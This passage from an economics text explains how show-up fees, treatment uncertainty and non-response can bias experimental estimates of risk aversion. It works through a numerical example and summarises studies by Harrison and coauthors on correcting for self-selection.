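Estimates of r describe the people who took part, and how experimenters recruit participants can affect how risk averse the group is. Suppose two sessions each pay $20 on average. The first pays $36 or $4 with even odds and has no show-up fee. The second pays a $10 show-up fee plus $18 or $2 with even odds, for a total of $28 or $12.

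| r | Value of the session without a fee | Value of the session with a fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 0.5 | $16.00 | $19.17 |
| 1 | $12.00 | $18.33 |

If the students value their time at $14, those with r = 1 will come only to the session with the fee. An experimenter who ran that session would find a higher average r in the same student population.

Harrison, Lau and Rutström (2009) found in *Risk Attitudes, Randomization to Treatment, and Self-Selection into Experiments* that guaranteed show-up fees can produce a more risk-averse sample than experimenters would otherwise get. Uncertainty about which treatment a volunteer will receive can have the opposite effect, because it puts off people who dislike risk. This selection changed the overall level of risk aversion but did not seem to change how it varied between demographic groups.

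A representative panel reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people can still decline to answer. In the Dutch study, only 499 of the 1,122 participants reported their savings. Researchers can correct for selection if they know something about the people who stayed away and have randomly varied the incentive to take part. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2020) did both in a Danish field experiment that followed people over time, using civil registry data on everyone they had invited. Correcting for who joined and who later dropped out significantly changed the estimated risk attitudes.
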